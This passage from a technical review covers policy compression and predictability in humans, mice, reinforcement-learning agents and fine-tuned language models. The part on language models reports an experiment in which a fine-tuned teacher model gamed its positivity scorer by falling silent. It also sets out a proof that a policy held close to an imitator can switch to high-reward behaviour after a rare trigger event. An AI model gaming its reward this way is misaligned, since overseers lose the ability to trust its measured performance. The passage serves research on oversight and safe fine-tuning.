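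People are also harder to predict in new conditions if they adjust the complexity of their policies to the incentives. A person who repeats one action when the reward is small may begin to distinguish between situations when it goes up, so an observer needs to know her incentives as well as her past behaviour to predict her. Some people may even seek out complex policies. Lai and Gershman mention evidence that players of games with no explicit reward sometimes prefer such policies, which give them more control over their surroundings.

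### Mice, sequences and new situations

Mice also appear to balance reward against state information. In *Policy complexity suppresses dopamine responses*, Gershman and Armin Lak found that mice making perceptual decisions earned close to the maximum reward possible for their policy complexity. When complexity was higher, rewards produced weaker responses in midbrain dopamine neurons, which help animals learn from rewards. Gershman and Lak suggest that this is how the brain penalises complex policies. A weaker response to a reward would do less to reinforce the policy that earned it.

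In *Value-complexity tradeoff explains mouse navigational learning*, Amir, Suliman-Lavie and colleagues (2020) studied mice in the Morris water maze, a pool where a mouse swims until it finds a hidden platform. They scored each route by its value, which depends on the energy it takes, and its complexity, which is how unlikely an untrained mouse is to take it. Their model fitted the animals' behaviour well.

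Their measure is closer to divergence from a reference policy than to state information per decision. An untrained mouse rarely swims straight to a hidden platform, so the direct route is complex by this measure, even though a trained mouse that takes it every time is easy to predict.

In her doctoral thesis, *Policy compression*, Lai (2024) also considers default policies. She draws on studies of brain lesions and the learning of movement sequences to propose that one part of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, learns a default policy based on past actions. In her account, a neighbouring part learns flexible policies that earn more reward, and the default limits how far they depart from it.

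The thesis also explains why people group actions into sequences, or chunks. Suppose a typist often writes "the". Once she has typed "t" and "h", she can usually predict the next letter from those keystrokes, so she needs less information from the page. Lai calls this conditional compression. In her experiments, people used chunks to reduce their mental load when events followed a regular order. Chunking makes an agent easier to predict only for observers who remember its last few actions.

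Prediction is harder when the situation is new to both the agent and the observer. Fang and Sims (2025), in *Humans learn generalizable representations through efficient coding*, argue that standard reinforcement learning explains little about how people carry experience over to new situations. Efficient coding means keeping only the information useful for the task. If people learn this way, an observer who knows which features a person attends to could guess which past experience she will apply to a new situation.

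### Repetition and randomness

The bias towards common actions is a real pattern, and it helps an observer predict both ordinary choices and mistakes. How much it helps depends on whether people with little information settle on a sensible default.

*Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* (2025) reports a direct test. Shuze Liu and Gershman gave 75 people six pictures and seven keys, with deadlines of half a second, one second and two seconds. Six of the keys each earned 1 point for one picture and lost 0.18 points for any other. The seventh key always earned 0.2 points. People lost 1 point if they missed the deadline.

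Shorter deadlines made people use less state information, press fewer different keys and choose the safe key more often. Policy complexity had a correlation of 0.67 with the number of different keys pressed. Some correlation is expected, because a person who presses only two keys can't use more than one bit per decision. Still, most participants became more regular under shorter deadlines, and most earned rewards not far below the frontier.

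But 13 of the 75 did much worse. They used little state information, pressed six or seven different keys, and earned less than they would have by always pressing the safe key. Pressing all seven keys at random would earn about 0.04 points per trial, compared with 0.2 for the safe key. Like the coin-tossing commuter, these 13 people had low policy complexity but were hard to predict. Liu and Gershman suggest that they had learned the value of each key poorly, which a limit on information can't explain by itself.

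Poor learning may also explain part of Gershman and Lai's results in patients. The patients had lower average policy complexity than the healthy group, and in both groups people with lower complexity tended to fall further below the frontier (r ≈ −0.6 in both). The two groups lay on the same curve of reward against complexity, so the patients could have been reasonably trading reward for less effort. But when Gershman and Lai fitted their model, most people's estimated default stayed close to an even spread over the three keys. Low complexity in that experiment therefore probably reflected noisier choices more often than a preference for one key.

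People who have to think of their own options may be more predictable. Liu and Gershman discuss earlier findings that people tend to think of generally good options, and that under short deadlines their answers to different questions become more alike, not just noisier. In their simulations with 16 states and 32 actions, considering generally good options first worked well for agents that used little state information and considered few actions. The advantage disappeared when the agent corrected for having sampled those options more often.

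Incentives can also make an animal less predictable. In *Mice adaptively generate choice variability in a deterministic task*, mice moved between three places to receive rewarding electrical brain stimulation, but they were never rewarded twice in a row at the same place. When all three places gave rewards, the mice mostly circled between them, with occasional U-turns. The researchers then rewarded a move only if it made the last ten choices harder to compress than the alternative would have, and the mice produced more varied sequences. A mouse can earn some of these rewards by choosing at random, which doesn't require it to remember its last nine choices.

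## Experiments with reinforcement learning agents

Researchers can only estimate how much information a person or a mouse uses, but with an artificial agent they can set the limit and choose what it covers. Experiments since 2021 have penalised agents for observations the agents failed to predict, for the state information used in each decision, for unpredictable movement, and for sequences of actions that are hard to compress. Each of these penalties makes behaviour simpler in some sense, but not all of them make it easier to predict.

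### Paying for what the agent failed to predict

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, limited the information an agent takes in over a whole sequence of observations. An agent that can predict its next observation needs less information from it. For example, a driver on a straight, empty road already knows roughly where her car will be in a second, so she learns little by glancing at the road.

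Their agent has three parts, which learn together. An encoder turns the current state s into a noisy internal representation z. A model predicts the next representation from the current one and the action. A policy chooses actions using only the representation. At each step, the agent receives

r + λ[log m(z′|z,a) − log φ(z′|s′)]

instead of the ordinary reward r. Here φ(z′|s′) is the probability that the encoder produces z′ after seeing the new state, and m(z′|z,a) is the probability that the model gave z′ beforehand. On average, the term in brackets is minus the KL divergence of the encoder's output from the prediction, so the agent pays only for information that the prediction lacked. Training adjusts the price λ until the average cost matches a chosen limit.

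The agent can use less information by predicting better or by going where prediction is easy, just as a driver with little attention to spare may prefer the motorway.

Eysenbach and colleagues compared their agent with three others that compress observations without comparing them to a learned prediction. Controlling Walker, a simulated two-legged robot, with a limit of 0.3 bits per observation, their agent earned a return (the total reward in an episode) of 3,562. Two of the others treated each observation separately and earned about 530. The third had a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, and earned 1,978. In theory, it could have learned the same strategy as their agent, and the researchers suspect that it fell short because recurrent networks are hard to train.

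The limit also changed how the agents behaved. Two driving simulations rewarded agents for getting ahead quickly without crashing. In one, agents could overtake by moving into the oncoming lane, and those with smaller budgets overtook fewer cars. In the other, the agent had to stay in its lane, and with a limit of 0.1 bits per observation it kept more than 30 metres behind the car in front. Agents used more bits per observation within 15 metres of another car, so keeping their distance used fewer bits. A walking robot with a tight limit took longer strides, because it needed many more bits each time a foot touched the ground.

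Eysenbach and colleagues didn't test whether an outside observer could predict the agent's actions, although a car that hangs back and rarely overtakes looks easy to predict. The only predictions in their objective are the agent's predictions of its own representations. The objective even rewards the encoder for being noisy, because −λ log φ(z′|s′) is larger when z′ is less likely. Any penalty on state information creates a similar incentive.

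### Acting without looking

An agent that predicts its own representations well can carry on when it sees nothing. At each step it uses the model's prediction in place of the encoder's output. This makes it an open-loop policy, one that carries out a predicted course of action without looking at new observations. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that

open-loop return ≥ normal return − R_max √(C/2),

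where R_max is the highest possible return and C is the information limit for a whole episode, in nats. Both quantities give less weight to later steps, according to a discount factor γ. The proof compares how likely each course of events is under the two policies:

1. The policies differ only in where z comes from, so the KL divergence between them is the total information cost, which is at most C.
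2. By a standard result called Pinsker's inequality, the probabilities that they give to any event then differ by at most √(C/2).
3. If returns lie between 0 and R_max, the average returns differ by at most R_max times that amount.

When C reaches 2 nats, the square root is 1 and the bound on the loss is R_max. No policy can lose more than that, so the bound guarantees nothing. With a discount factor of 0.99, 2 nats per episode is 0.02 nats per step, or 0.029 bits. A Walker agent with 0.3 bits per observation is at about ten times this threshold. To guarantee a loss of no more than a tenth of R_max, C can be at most 0.02 nats per episode, or about 0.0003 bits per step.

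Another of their theorems has no such threshold. When all rewards are positive, an agent that maximises a scaled logarithm of each reward minus the information cost also raises a lower bound on its open-loop return. This is a reason to expect compressed agents to cope without observations, but the bound may be far below the return they actually earn.

The better evidence comes from an experiment in which Eysenbach and colleagues deleted each observation with a fixed probability, testing values up to 100%, where the agent saw nothing. None of the agents had been trained for this. All the methods earned about the same reward when no observations were missing, but when many were, the compressed agents earned more than the others, including ordinary agents with a separately trained model to fill the gaps. The compressed Walker agent in this test had a limit of 3 bits per observation, about a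 hundred times the level at which the bound becomes empty, so good open-loop performance is possible far outside the range that the bound covers.

### Changes in the environment

Agents that use less information about their surroundings should be less affected when those surroundings change. Eysenbach and colleagues tested this with Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. An adversary made whichever small changes to the robot's situation would do the most harm. Agents that used 3 bits or more per observation flipped over, while agents that used fewer stayed upright. Compressed agents also coped better when the researchers made the robot's body heavier or reduced its friction. The researchers made these changes much larger than those in earlier studies because ordinary agents could already handle the smaller ones. The researchers don't claim that compression is the best way to make an agent robust.

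They also tested whether skills carried over to new tasks. An agent learned to push an object to different positions with a robot arm, and the researchers then used its representations as ready-made commands in other tasks, such as opening a drawer. This made learning much faster, but in the task of pushing an object past a wall, an agent that learned from scratch eventually did better.

Their theoretical result on transfer bounds the risk of overfitting. Suppose b random bits determine every chance event in an environment, so each string of bits gives one fixed version of it. The probability that the policy's return in one version differs from its overall average by more than ε is at most (C + 1)/(2bε² − 1). If returns run from 0 to 1, C is 2 and b is 1,000, the probability of a gap above 0.1 is at most 16%. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that this result may be useful when an agent learns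 from a fixed record of past behaviour, where it can easily mistake chance events for regularities.

Wu and Sims measured how well agents adapt when the environment keeps changing. Their method, MI-SARSA, adds a penalty on policy complexity to SARSA, a standard algorithm that updates its estimate of each action's value after every step. MI-SARSA subtracts λ[log π(a|s) − log P(a)] from each reward, where P(a) is a running average of the agent's past actions. Unlike the penalty Eysenbach and colleagues used, this one counts all the state information in a decision, even if the agent could have predicted the state.

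The researchers used two small grids. In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses ice with holes in it, and in Cliff Walking, it has to get from one end of a cliff to the other without falling off. Each agent spent 100 episodes in each of 20 versions of one grid. The holes were in different places in each version of the lake, and most versions of the cliff had three monsters to avoid. The researchers tried 51 penalties and trained 50 agents at each. To measure how much a change hurt performance, they compared the average return over the last 20 episodes in one version with the average over the first 20 in the next.

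Agents with little or no penalty lost a lot of reward each time the environment changed. Higher penalties made these losses smaller but also steadily reduced the return agents reached by the end of each version. Measuring the size of the loss favours weak agents, because those that have learned little have less reward to lose. Some heavily penalised agents did better after a change than before it. Wu and Sims explain that these agents were still learning slowly when the environment changed, so the improvement doesn't show that they had transferred any skill.

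The penalty also affected where the agents used state information. At high penalties they followed their default over much of the grid and departed from it mainly near holes, near the goal and along the cliff edge. An observer who knew only the default would therefore predict their actions least accurately where a wrong move does the most harm.

Wu and Sims mostly report that simpler policies vary more between training runs. If so, what an observer learns from one such agent may not apply to another trained in the same way. Part of this variation may come from the algorithm, which makes agents more likely to choose actions with higher estimated values. How strongly a given difference in value affects the choice is fixed, so if a penalty brings the estimated values closer together, the agent spreads its choices more evenly.

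### Paying for unpredictable movement

Jarne Ornia and colleagues penalise the entropy rate directly. They first posted their method, Predictability-Aware RL, in 2023 and revised the paper in 2025. The agent maximises its discounted reward minus k times the entropy rate, where k sets the strength of the penalty.

The entropy rate doesn't work as an ordinary penalty at each step, because it depends on the whole set of probabilities in the agent's policy. Jarne Ornia and colleagues therefore use a substitute, the entropy of the next state for someone who knows the current state *and* the action. Their proof that some deterministic policy minimises the true entropy rate then has three steps:

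1. For any policy, the average of the substitute is no higher than the entropy rate, because not knowing the action can only add uncertainty.
2. For a deterministic policy the two are equal, because the state reveals the action.
3. The substitute depends only on the state and the action, so a standard theorem guarantees that some deterministic policy has the lowest possible average.

No policy has a lower entropy rate than this one. Its entropy rate equals its average substitute, while any other policy has an average substitute at least as high as this one's and an entropy rate at least as high as its own average substitute.

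The proof assumes that the number of states is finite and that policies keep visiting all of them. It also concerns the best possible policy, which training may not find. The substitute does not directly discourage the agent from choosing at random. If the result of every action is certain, the substitute is zero for all policies, including one that picks every action at random. It mainly steers the agent away from unpredictable surroundings.

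This effect appeared in two grid tasks. In one, the agent could flip a switch to freeze a moving obstacle, but doing so slightly reduced its reward. In the other, it could take a route around a slippery area where it had a 35% chance of spinning in a random direction. Agents with the new penalty consistently froze the obstacle and avoided the slippery area, whereas ordinary agents didn't learn to do either.

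For larger tasks, the researchers trained a network to predict the next state and used the logarithm of its squared error to estimate the entropy rate. These estimates can be negative, and lower values mean more predictable movement. The network receives the agent's action as an input, whereas a person watching the agent would have to predict the action too.

In the highway simulation, the agent earned reward for driving fast in traffic and lost reward for collisions. The baseline was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in each update.

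| Agent | Reward per episode | Steps per episode | Average speed | Entropy rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 18.88 | 24.41 | 5.62 | −0.88 |
| Penalty k = 0.1 | 21.05 | 28.56 | 5.11 | −1.43 |
| Penalty k = 0.5 | 21.03 | 29.60 | 5.06 | −1.51 |
| Penalty k = 1 | 20.89 | 29.61 | 5.05 | −1.51 |

The agents with a penalty slowed down and stopped overtaking, much like Eysenbach and colleagues' compressed drivers. They earned more reward per episode because their episodes lasted longer, but the reward per step fell from 0.77 with PPO to 0.71 at k = 1. The entropy rate fell from −0.88 to −1.51, which means that the network's typical squared error roughly halved. Most of that improvement came from the smallest penalty.

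Predictability reduced reward more at a roundabout. The agent with the lowest entropy rate, −2.13, earned 17.99 per episode, while the others earned between 22.53 and 29.26 with entropy rates between −0.55 and −0.23. Rewards varied a lot between episodes, so the exact difference is uncertain. The same penalty that produced cautious driving on the highway encouraged speed here, and this agent drove the fastest, averaging 3.75 compared with 2.65 to 3.09 for the others. Jarne Ornia and colleagues explain that the roundabout was the main source of unpredictability, so the agent crossed it as quickly as possible. Its episodes were also the shortest, perhaps because it crashed more often.

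Results on simulated robots were also mixed. With Ant, a penalty of 0.05 lowered the entropy rate slightly, from 0.80 to 0.66, and left the return about the same. At 0.5, the entropy rate fell to −5.00 and the return halved, from 2,459 to 1,204. The robot stayed within a tiny part of its usual range of positions, so it probably became predictable mainly by moving less. With HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, when the agents always took their average action instead of choosing at random around it, a penalty of 0.25 lowered the entropy rate from 0.82 to −0.37 and raised the return from 5,192 to 5,687.

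### State information and trajectory entropy compared

Jarne Ornia and colleagues also compared their method with Robust Predictable Control on three robots. For this test they built their penalty into soft actor-critic, the algorithm that Robust Predictable Control uses. They also tested DDPG, an older algorithm whose policies are deterministic.

| Agent | HalfCheetah: return | HalfCheetah: entropy rate | Ant: return | Ant: entropy rate | Hopper: return | Hopper: entropy rate |
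|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy-rate penalty, k = 1 | 11,134 | −0.02 | 6,173 | −0.70 | 1,557 | −4.28 |
| Robust Predictable Control, 5 bits | 6,004 | 2.55 | 5,640 | 1.92 | 2,457 | 1.19 |
| Robust Predictable Control, 2 bits | 5,105 | 2.94 | 2,085 | 1.81 | 2,667 | 0.98 |
| DDPG | 10,830 | 3.84 | 1,371 | 4.14 | 1,080 | 0.89 |

Cutting the information limit from 5 bits to 2 had little effect on the entropy rate, which fell slightly for Ant and Hopper (a one-legged robot) and rose for HalfCheetah. Ant's return, however, dropped by more than 60%. Penalizing the entropy rate made movement by far the most predictable on all three robots, but it also reduced the return on Hopper.

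Jarne Ornia and colleagues describe this comparison as only qualitative, because Robust Predictable Control, unlike their own method, doesn't aim to lower the entropy rate. They also replaced Robust Predictable Control's learned encoder with one that passes the state through unchanged, so that they could measure every agent in the same way. The original agent used its encoder to discard most of the state, so it might have moved more predictably than this version.

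DDPG's movements on HalfCheetah and Ant were the hardest for the network to predict, even though DDPG's policy is deterministic. The simulators have no randomness either, so anyone who knew the policy and the simulator exactly could predict every movement. But the network had to learn the pattern from examples, so the reported entropy rates reflect how easily a network can learn the movement more than how random it is. Ease of learning may be closer to what a human observer needs to know, but people and networks differ in what they learn easily.

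Small errors can also grow. According to Serfilippi and colleagues, Young and Pugeault (2024) found that tiny changes in the starting state can send a trained agent on a very different course. An observer with slightly inaccurate measurements might then predict the next step well but the hundredth step badly, even if the policy is deterministic. Young and Pugeault added a penalty on this sensitivity to encourage more stable and predictable movement.

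### Rewarding compressible sequences of actions

The observer in Saanum and colleagues' experiments sees only the agent's earlier actions. Walking and running consist of repeated movements, so a good sequence of actions in such tasks should also be easy to compress. Saanum and colleagues tested two ways of rewarding agents for compressible sequences.

An agent called SPAC learns alongside a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, which predicts its next action from its recent ones. The agent receives

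r − λ[log π(a|s) − log p(a|recent actions)],

so it gains when the transformer finds its actions likely. It can benefit from going where its actions will be regular, or from early actions that reveal what it will do later. The other agent, LZ-SAC, replaces the transformer with LZ4, a file compressor that shortens data by replacing repeated passages with references to earlier copies. The agent loses reward according to how many extra bits LZ4 needs when its newest action joins the sequence. Both agents also keep soft actor-critic's bonus for randomness in each action.

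A small grid experiment shows how a preference for simple action sequences differs from a penalty on single actions. The shortest path to the goal alternates between going up and going right. After training, ordinary soft actor-critic took several different paths. An agent penalized for using state information, with Leibfried and Grau-Moya's method, went all the way up and then all the way right. The agents that preferred simple sequences took the alternating path, because a repeating pattern is easy to predict even though the action changes at every step.

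Saanum and colleagues then trained each agent five times on eight simulated control tasks.

- LZ-SAC learned faster than soft actor-critic and the agent that paid for state information in most tasks, and often reached a higher return. At worst it matched soft actor-critic. Halving soft actor-critic's incentive to act randomly didn't close the gap, so LZ-SAC's advantage wasn't only that it behaved less randomly.
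- SPAC did best on two tasks, swinging up a jointed pendulum and steering a fish. On hopping, running and walking tasks it earned only about 75% as much as LZ-SAC. It produced the most regular movement, though. It held some of its joints at a constant setting and switched others back and forth between two extremes.

SPAC earned the most reward per bit on five tasks, and LZ-SAC on the other three. The bits measure the entropy of the agent's actions, which equals the policy complexity because the researchers ran the policies without randomness.

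When the researchers added random errors to the observations, LZ-SAC earned the highest return at every noise level. At the highest level, however, its return fell to 28% of its normal value, about the same as soft actor-critic's 30%. SPAC and the agent penalized for using state information lost a smaller share of their reward, but that may simply be because they started with lower rewards, as in Wu and Sims's experiments.

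The researchers also tested whether the agents' habits were useful without observations. Each agent chose its first 15 actions normally, and then the transformer or the compressor generated the rest of the episode from the actions so far. The transformer generally earned the most reward. The compressor came close on some running and walking tasks, although it had not been trained on them. On the fish task, the transformer did worse than random actions after 15 normal actions, but better than them after 25. An observer who relies on past behaviour may likewise need to watch for a while before seeing the pattern.

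Saanum and colleagues note that a powerful enough sequence model could learn to predict very complicated behaviour, so the agent could behave that way without a penalty and a person watching might find no pattern. They suggest also penalising the description length of the sequence model, which would make the agent's regularities simple to describe.

### When regular behaviour is cheap

Some tasks seem to need little randomness even during training. Serfilippi and colleagues compared their bonus, which discourages both deterministic and uniform policies, with the standard entropy bonus at five strengths and with no bonus. Neither bonus changed the final results on CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, or on a car-racing game. A designer could probably remove the incentive for randomness in such tasks without losing reward. Other tasks in the study were harder to learn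 without that incentive.

Tasks also differ in how much state information they require. Limiting state and action information separately, as Rosas does, can show which limit reduces an agent's performance. If an agent performs almost as well with a tight limit on one kind of information, most of that information was irrelevant to the task. This could help a designer choose a budget, at least for small problems.

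### Limits of grids, robots and driving simulators

These researchers measured predictability with the agent's own model, a network that had already been given the action, a transformer or a file compressor. None of them asked people to predict what an agent would do. A driver following one of these cars would have to predict what it will do from its position and speed, and might notice different regularities.

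These tasks favour simple behaviour. A running robot can repeat the same stride for a whole episode, and a car on a highway can stay in its lane. An agent that handles a different request every few minutes has no such routine to repeat, so its behaviour might be hard to compress without making it worse at its job. Wu and Sims's agents could also see the full state of a small grid. Jarne Ornia and colleagues warn that the entropy rate is much harder to estimate when an agent sees only part of its surroundings.

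The other cars in the driving simulations were programs, so the experiments can't show whether people would drive more safely around a slower, more regular car or start cutting in front of it. In all these tasks, the researchers also wrote the reward themselves, and the agent had no reason to behave differently when someone was watching.

Average measures can also hide rare events. Suppose an agent is perfectly predictable for 9,999 steps and then picks one of 1,024 actions uniformly at random. That choice has 10 bits of entropy but adds only 0.001 bits per step to the average. A penalty on the entropy rate would barely discourage it, even if most of the actions did serious damage.

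## Evidence from language models

A language model is also a policy. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the model gives every possible token a probability. It is often simpler to treat the whole prompt as the state and the whole reply as the action.

The experiments below limited a model's divergence from a reference model, the size of a change to its weights, the number of words in a description, or the amount of reasoning. None limited how many bits of information about the prompt a reply could carry, so they test the theory of state-information budgets only indirectly.

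### The divergence budget in fine-tuning

Developers first train a language model to predict text and then fine-tune it, often by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, each reply earns a reward, and training makes high-reward replies more likely. Because the reward is an imperfect measure of what developers want, they often add a penalty for diverging from a reference model π_ref, usually the model as it was before this stage. The fine-tuned model then maximises

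average reward − λ KL(π‖π_ref).

This is the fixed-default problem from the theory of free energy, so the best policy is

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/λ),

where x is the prompt, y is the reply and r is the reward. The sign ∝ means "equal up to a factor that makes the probabilities add up to 1".

Suppose the reference model has 100 equally likely replies to a prompt, and one of them earns 0.5 more reward than each of the others. Fine-tuning with λ at 0.1 per nat multiplies that reply's weight by e⁵, or about 148, and raises its probability from 1% to 60%. For an observer who knows the prompt and the policy, uncertainty about the reply falls from 6.64 bits to 3.62 bits. This drop of 3.02 bits equals the model's divergence from its reference.

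A tighter budget would have left the replies *more* varied, like those of the reference model. Optimizing for the reward makes this model predictable, and the divergence penalty limits this effect.

The formula also predicts that if every correct reply earns 1 and every wrong one earns 0, fine-tuning makes wrong replies rarer but leaves the correct ones in their original proportions relative to one another. Without the penalty, any mixture of correct replies earns the full reward, so training may settle on one of them.

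### Choosing the best of several replies

Developers can also get better replies without changing the model. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n replies and a program keeps the one with the highest reward.

To find the divergence, let u be the fraction of the reference model's replies that score below the chosen one. For a single random reply, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its probability density is nuⁿ⁻¹, so the divergence is the average of ln(nuⁿ⁻¹). The average of ln u is −1/n, which gives

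KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 16, this is 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84 nats, or 2.65 bits. The calculation assumes that no two replies have the same reward. Ties reduce the divergence, so in general the formula is an upper bound. If the model has 1,024 equally likely replies with different rewards, choosing the best of 16 reduces an observer's uncertainty from 10 bits to about 7.4.

Best-of-16 can make a reply at most 16 times as likely as it is under the reference model. Quantilizers, which choose at random from the top fraction of a trusted policy's actions, have a similar cap. Limiting a policy to the same divergence as best-of-16, 1.84 nats, doesn't impose such a cap. Suppose the reference model gives a certain reply once in 22,000 attempts. Best-of-16 would give it at most 0.07% of the time, but another policy with the same divergence could give it 24% of the time.

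### Small divergences from an imitator

A divergence penalty is meant to stop the model from doing things its reference would almost never do. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines how well this works when the reference merely imitates the people whose behaviour the developers trust.

Suppose a trusted nurse never gives a certain drug, but a model trained to imitate her gives it to one patient in a thousand because its training data included too few cases to rule that out. A new policy identical to the model has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the nurse, so keeping a policy close to an imitator doesn't guarantee keeping it close to the person imitated.

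Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of the trusted behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight, with each extra bit halving the weight. The proof runs roughly as follows:

1. Take any program that predicts the trusted people. Add an instruction to switch to a policy with nearly the highest possible reward once some event E has happened.
2. The instruction adds Δ bits, enough to describe the reward, the event, the target level of reward and a search procedure. The new program therefore starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the old one.
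3. If E has never happened, the two programs have made identical predictions, so past data can't change their relative weights.
4. Once E happens, an agent can follow the high-reward policy with a total divergence from the imitator of at most about Δ bits, however long it continues.

The bound is the same whether the trusted people are careful or reckless, and it doesn't depend directly on the amount of training data. More data leaves fewer simple events that have never happened, but Cohen and colleagues prove that their number falls extremely slowly. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions after training on enormous data sets.

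As with the maze-solving program, a policy with a short description can still do elaborate things. In this argument, the danger comes from simplicity, because an imitator that considers many possibilities needs especially strong evidence to rule out simple behaviour.

### A teacher that stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model, Mixtral, to play a teacher in a written conversation. The original Mixtral played the student and served as the reference. A separate program scored each student reply from 0 to 1 by how positive it sounded. An empty reply counted as neutral and received 0.5.

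The researchers gave the teacher a total divergence budget of 10 or 20 nats for a 256-token conversation. They trained three agents with the 20-nat budget and four with the 10-nat budget, then discarded one of the four because it had learned too little.

With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. It spent much of the budget on the first few silences. After those, the original model also predicted silence, so staying silent used little more of the budget. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which left room for more rewards before the conversation ended. With 10 nats, it used the same strategy but followed it less reliably.

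GPT-3.5 Turbo, another language model, then compared pairs of transcripts.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Original model against 10 nats | Original, 84.7% | Original, 71.0% |
| Original model against 20 nats | Original, 88.7% | Original, 96.0% |
| 10 nats against 20 nats | 10 nats, 82.3% | 10 nats, 85.7% |

The agents with the *looser* budget behaved more simply, as in the example with 100 replies. Their silence was easier to predict than ordinary teaching, and also worse. (The judge's second question combined complexity with unpredictability, so the answers can't separate the two.)

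With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always produce a pattern that the reference produces in only one of about 22,000 (e¹⁰) conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps saying nothing in response to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the fine-tuned teacher was further from human conversation than from the model that imitated human conversation.

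Spreading the same budget over a longer conversation didn't restore normal teaching. Silent replies were about as frequent as in the shorter conversation when the budget was 10 nats, and more frequent when it was 20. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider the total divergence over a conversation instead of the average per token.

This experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that a fine-tuned model can exploit an imitator's tendency to continue a simple pattern. It doesn't show that high-reward policies are generally simple, because silence received a high reward only because of a quirk in the scoring. Mixtral is also far from an ideal Bayesian imitator.

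Other measures of distance may protect even less. Total variation distance, for example, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to the same event. When that distance is limited, the best policy raises the probability only of actions that maximise the imperfect reward, even if the reference is the trusted policy itself.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator of trusted people. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any still-plausible explanation of their behavior, and asks for help with the remaining probability. If the trusted people never take an action, then with high probability the imitator gives it zero probability, and so does any policy with finite divergence from the imitator. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

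### How few bits a large improvement needs

Fine-tuning can also have a description-length budget, a limit on the number of bits used to record how the model has changed. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026), this budget was as small as 26 bytes, or 208 bits.

The TinyLoRA method keeps the original weights and adds a change built from fixed matrices. Training adjusts only a few numbers that determine how much of each matrix to add, and layers can share those numbers. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7.6 billion parameters, after reinforcement learning on maths problems. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, and AIME is a much harder competition.

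| Parameters trained | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | Average of six maths tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 3.3% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 91.8% | 16.0% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 16.7% | 53.2% |
| 100,352 | 92.8% | 16.7% | 54.6% |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7% | 20.0% | 55.2% |

Training just 13 parameters produced about two-thirds of the average gain from training the whole model, and training 196 produced 87%. The scores in the top and bottom rows come from an earlier study, so differences in procedure may explain part of the gains.

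The size of the gain on GSM8K is unclear. Morris and colleagues write that a separate run on that data raised the score from 76% to 91%, but their table lists 76% as the starting score of a smaller model with 3 billion parameters. In the table, the 7-billion-parameter model gained less than four points.

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy worked solutions, did worse than reinforcement learning with so few parameters. It reached 83% on GSM8K with 13 parameters and 84% with 120, compared with 91% and 95% for reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model copying solutions has to store irrelevant details, such as the wording of the solutions. In reinforcement learning, a right-or-wrong reward provides at most one bit of useful information per answer and little else to store.

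One possible reason 208 bits are enough is that the model already contained the knowledge and training only had to change its style, perhaps by making its answers longer. The formula for fine-tuning makes this plausible, because if a model solves a problem in a quarter of its attempts, a divergence of 2 bits is enough for it to solve that problem every time.

These 208 bits describe only the change. A complete description of the new policy must also include the original model, whose weights take up about 15 gigabytes. A tight limit on the size of an update can still allow large changes in behaviour.

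The result may also depend on the model and the subject. Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance, and Llama barely improved with fewer than five trained parameters. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen's original training data may have included similar problems. They tested only maths, and they measured performance but did not test whether the models' answers became more alike.

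### A word budget for drawing agents

Another experiment bears more directly on the intuition that a limited agent has to simplify. In *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks*, Auber (2026) let language models draw on a shared canvas. Each agent controlled a square of 20 × 20 pixels, could see the whole picture, and had no goal.

Without a limit, the agents made elaborate individual drawings that didn't fit together. Auber then gave each agent a word budget. An agent that could describe the emerging collective forms within the budget was free to act on its description, while the others had to copy a neighbour's pixels. The shapes became simpler, boundaries between squares began to disappear, and patterns spread across the canvas.

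The copying rule alone could have produced much of this, because agents that copy their neighbours end up drawing similar things. The session shown without a budget also had 25 agents, while the one with a budget had nine. A fair comparison would keep the number of agents constant and test the copying rule and the word budget separately.

Auber calls the experiments preliminary and the results suggestive. The sessions lasted about an hour, and Auber set the word budget by trial and error. In a later phase, Auber removed the budget and instead gave the agents high scores for complex pictures with short descriptions. They still produced coherent scenes, including a cat drinking milk, so a word budget isn't necessary for coherence.

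The word budget also restricted just the length of descriptions. The agents still received the whole canvas and may have examined all of it before writing even a one-word report.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

An observer can plan for a model that always makes the same mistake more easily than for one that makes a different mistake each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is of each kind. They asked models the same questions at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

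error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error due to variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and approaches 1 if its mistakes are inconsistent.

This differs from conditional action entropy, H(A|S). Suppose a question has two answers, A and B, and A is correct. On the Brier score, one of the study's measures (based on squared differences between probabilities), three models compare as follows.

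| How the model answers | Error-incoherence | Uncertainty if the observer sees the question, H(A\|S) |
|---|---|---|
| Always B | 0 | 0 bits |
| A half the time | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| A 90% of the time | 0.9 | 0.47 bits |

The third model has the highest error-incoherence, but its answers are easier to predict than the second model's. This is possible because error-incoherence describes the pattern of a model's errors, regardless of how rare they are.

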